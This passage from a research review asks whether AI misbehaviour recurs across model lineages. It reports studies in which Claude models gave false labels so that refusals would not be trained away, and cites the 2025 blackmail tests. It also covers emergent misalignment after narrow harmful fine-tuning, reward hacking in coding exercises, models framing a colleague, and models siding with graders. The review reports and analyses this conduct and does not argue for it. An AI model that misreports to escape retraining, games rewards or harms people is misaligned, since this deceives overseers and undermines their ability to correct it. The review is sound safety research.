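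In one test, however, Claude models gave false labels much more often than models from other companies. The researchers asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions, when it had refused on ethical grounds. They said that a truthful label would be used to train future models out of such refusals. Five Claude models gave the false label in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other companies. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74% to 3%, so the consequence was influencing the label. The similarity among the Claude models could come from shared ancestry or from Anthropic's training of each one. The test may also exaggerate the similarity, because the researchers chose refusals by a Claude model on subjects that Claude models tend to care about.

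The evidence favours a combination of causes for the 2025 blackmail. Pretraining text shaped how the models predicted an AI would behave, safety training for chat did not cover the situation, and the test offered few alternatives. The evidence on the first two causes comes mainly from Claude, but other developers' training plausibly had a similar gap. It is therefore reasonable to predict similar behaviour in a similar test from a new lineage that is pretrained on human text and given tools without safety training that covers their use. This prediction does not extend to a rate of 80% or 96%, because those figures depended on the scenario, and the rate was much lower in later Claude models after their training changed.

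### Broad misconduct after narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is broad misconduct that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code and the models began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Later work produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. The models in these experiments only learned to imitate examples, so the effect doesn't require goal-directed training.

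In 2025, Soligo and colleagues looked for a common mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the Soligo team's method, which subtracts a model's average internal activity during harmless answers from its average during harmful ones. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity. Adding this direction to the model's activity makes misconduct more common, and removing it makes misconduct rarer. The directions from models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

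These models were fine-tuned from one base model, so they count as a single case. They may have inherited the direction from that model, in which case we can't infer from the result whether an unrelated model has a similar direction.

Two studies of models before fine-tuning support the idea that much of the effect is inherited. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how harmful its answer would be afterwards. Li and colleagues measured the distance of each of 822 questions from the centre of the fine-tuning data in the base model's representations. After fine-tuning, the questions closest to the data drew the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Similarity in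 the base model's representations therefore strongly influences where the misconduct spreads.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether models fine-tuned from the same base also use the same attention heads. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the medical, financial and sports data. For each model, they ranked 368 heads by how far each pushed the base model's activity in the harmful direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, whereas three random top fives would share about 0.001 heads on average. The researchers then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the base model's output.

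| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Moving their outputs from one fine-tuned model to another restored on average between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on which answers the model preferred. The evidence is limited because this test and the one in the table used only nine questions, and the medical model had written all the answers used to find the heads.

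Haseeb and Tahir describe their finding as holding within a common architecture, but their three models also share pretrained weights, so the finding may not extend to a Qwen model trained from a different initialisation.

Even models fine-tuned from the same base don't always share the direction. In Li and colleagues' experiments with an OLMo model, the directions from fine-tuning on medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it misbehave more often. In a Qwen model, the direction from medical advice had a similarity of only 0.46 to the direction from the same advice rewritten as code. Rewriting data in a different format roughly halved the rate of misconduct on average. The common direction may therefore be specific to harmful advice.

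The behaviour is widespread. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied 12 open models from four families, with between 8 and 671 billion weights, and also reproduced the original result in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Larger models tended to show more of the behaviour, and the correlation with size was 0.90 after medical fine-tuning. If the trend continued, a larger future system would be more susceptible. But the 12 models come from four families, so they are fewer than 12 independent cases.

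Models given the same label can misbehave in different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight open models on eight kinds of misconduct after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates could have very different profiles. The paper also notes that most studies use the original work's small set of questions, and that the rates depend on the questions, the model that grades the answers and the thresholds for counting an answer as harmful. Here too, some of the agreement between studies may therefore come from a shared test.

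Common selection pressure could explain why the behaviour recurs. Li and colleagues cite later work by Soligo's group arguing that training can produce broad misconduct more easily than misconduct confined to one subject. If that is true of networks in general, a new lineage should be susceptible too. "What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?" gives this some support, because none of the learning schedules it tested produced a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. However, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the broad misconduct appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and that stopping early often prevented it. The broad misconduct may therefore come mainly from fitting the last part of the data.

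Shared human text could also contribute, since a model trained on many villains' words may continue in that voice after fine-tuning on a few harmful examples. Li and colleagues dispute this account. When they used instructions to make a model adopt an evil character, its harmful answers did not follow the pattern of distance from the fine-tuning data. Text about AI in particular does not seem decisive, because Tice and colleagues added good examples to pretraining and their models were still not protected against emergent misalignment.

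Common descent best explains the mechanism that fine-tuned models share, while the recurrence of the behaviour in separate families suggests common selection pressure. A model from a new family will probably show some broad misconduct if it is fine-tuned for long enough on harmful advice. These experiments give no basis for predicting which attention heads will be involved, or for assuming that a direction found with one kind of data will work for another.

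### Misconduct after learning to exploit rewards

Reward hacking means earning a training reward without doing the intended task, for example by writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this during reinforcement learning on the company's own coding exercises also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The result suggests that flawed rewards could be a common selection pressure towards broad misbehaviour.

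Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They used two sizes of OLMo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's openly published model family. The coding exercises had three deliberate loopholes. Some models received a description of the loopholes and an instruction not to use them. Others first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the loopholes, then did the exercises with no mention of them.

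With the description, all four models learned to exploit the loopholes in most runs. With the documents, both OLMo models did, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Broad misconduct was much less consistent. After training with the documents, the OLMo models averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% across the misconduct tests. Most of the increase came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague. The smaller OLMo model did this 65% of the time with one random seed and 39% with another.

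To help separate the effect of the rewards from other causes, the researchers ran the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed. The larger OLMo model misbehaved significantly more when the loopholes were open, so learning to exploit rewards probably contributed. The result for the smaller model was less clear, because its misbehaviour also rose slightly when the loopholes were closed.

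The researchers also tested models that had read the documents but had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. The larger OLMo and GPT-OSS models already misbehaved more than before, so some of their misconduct came from text about exploiting rewards. MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such effect in their models. In a further experiment that combined the documents with the description, the larger GPT-OSS model learned to exploit the loopholes but its misconduct score fell, so reward hacking alone is not enough to produce broad misconduct.

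Golechha and colleagues also changed the tests, because the original versions sometimes counted confused or nonsensical answers as misconduct and some of the grading was specific to Claude. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

Model families can also differ in how readily they exploit unfamiliar loopholes after similar training. According to EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, fine-tuning on a set of known exploits made Qwen models better at using new ones only when someone asked them to. It made GPT-OSS models use new exploits more often whether or not anyone asked.

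Reward exploitation may be more predictable than the wider misconduct. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that it can emerge in an otherwise well-behaved model when the reward is imperfect and the training pressure is strong enough. The paper also notes that earlier large-scale studies leave open whether the behaviour comes purely from reinforcement learning or was already latent after pretraining and fine-tuning. One way to find out how much reinforcement learning adds is to test the same model at several points during it.

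OpenAI did this with saved versions of its o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. For each version, the researchers trained two copies on documents about a neutral feature of coding style. One copy read that the grader liked the feature and that an opposing authority disliked it. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then calculated

grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the feature) − (how often the second copy does)

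If the first copy uses the feature in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The model increasingly followed the grader's preference as reinforcement learning went on. In a separate study of o3 and newer models, OpenAI found that reasoning about grading and oversight also increased during reinforcement learning, including in games and ordinary tests of ability.

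These results fit the common selection pressure explanation well, because they show a tendency growing under the kind of training that would reward it. A model that works out what the grader wants will usually earn more reward, whichever company trains it. But both studies come from one developer, and siding with a grader on coding style is very different from blackmail.

A new lineage trained through long reinforcement learning with imperfect rewards will probably learn to exploit some of them if it discovers the loopholes. It is much harder to predict whether it will also misbehave more widely, which seems to depend on the starting model and on what its training data contained about reward hacking. Golechha and colleagues point out that documents about reward hacking could easily enter pretraining data and may already have done so. Developers of a new lineage could measure misconduct before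 reinforcement learning begins, then compare training runs with the known loopholes open and closed. If misconduct were already high before reinforcement learning, they would have to look for its source in the pretraining data.
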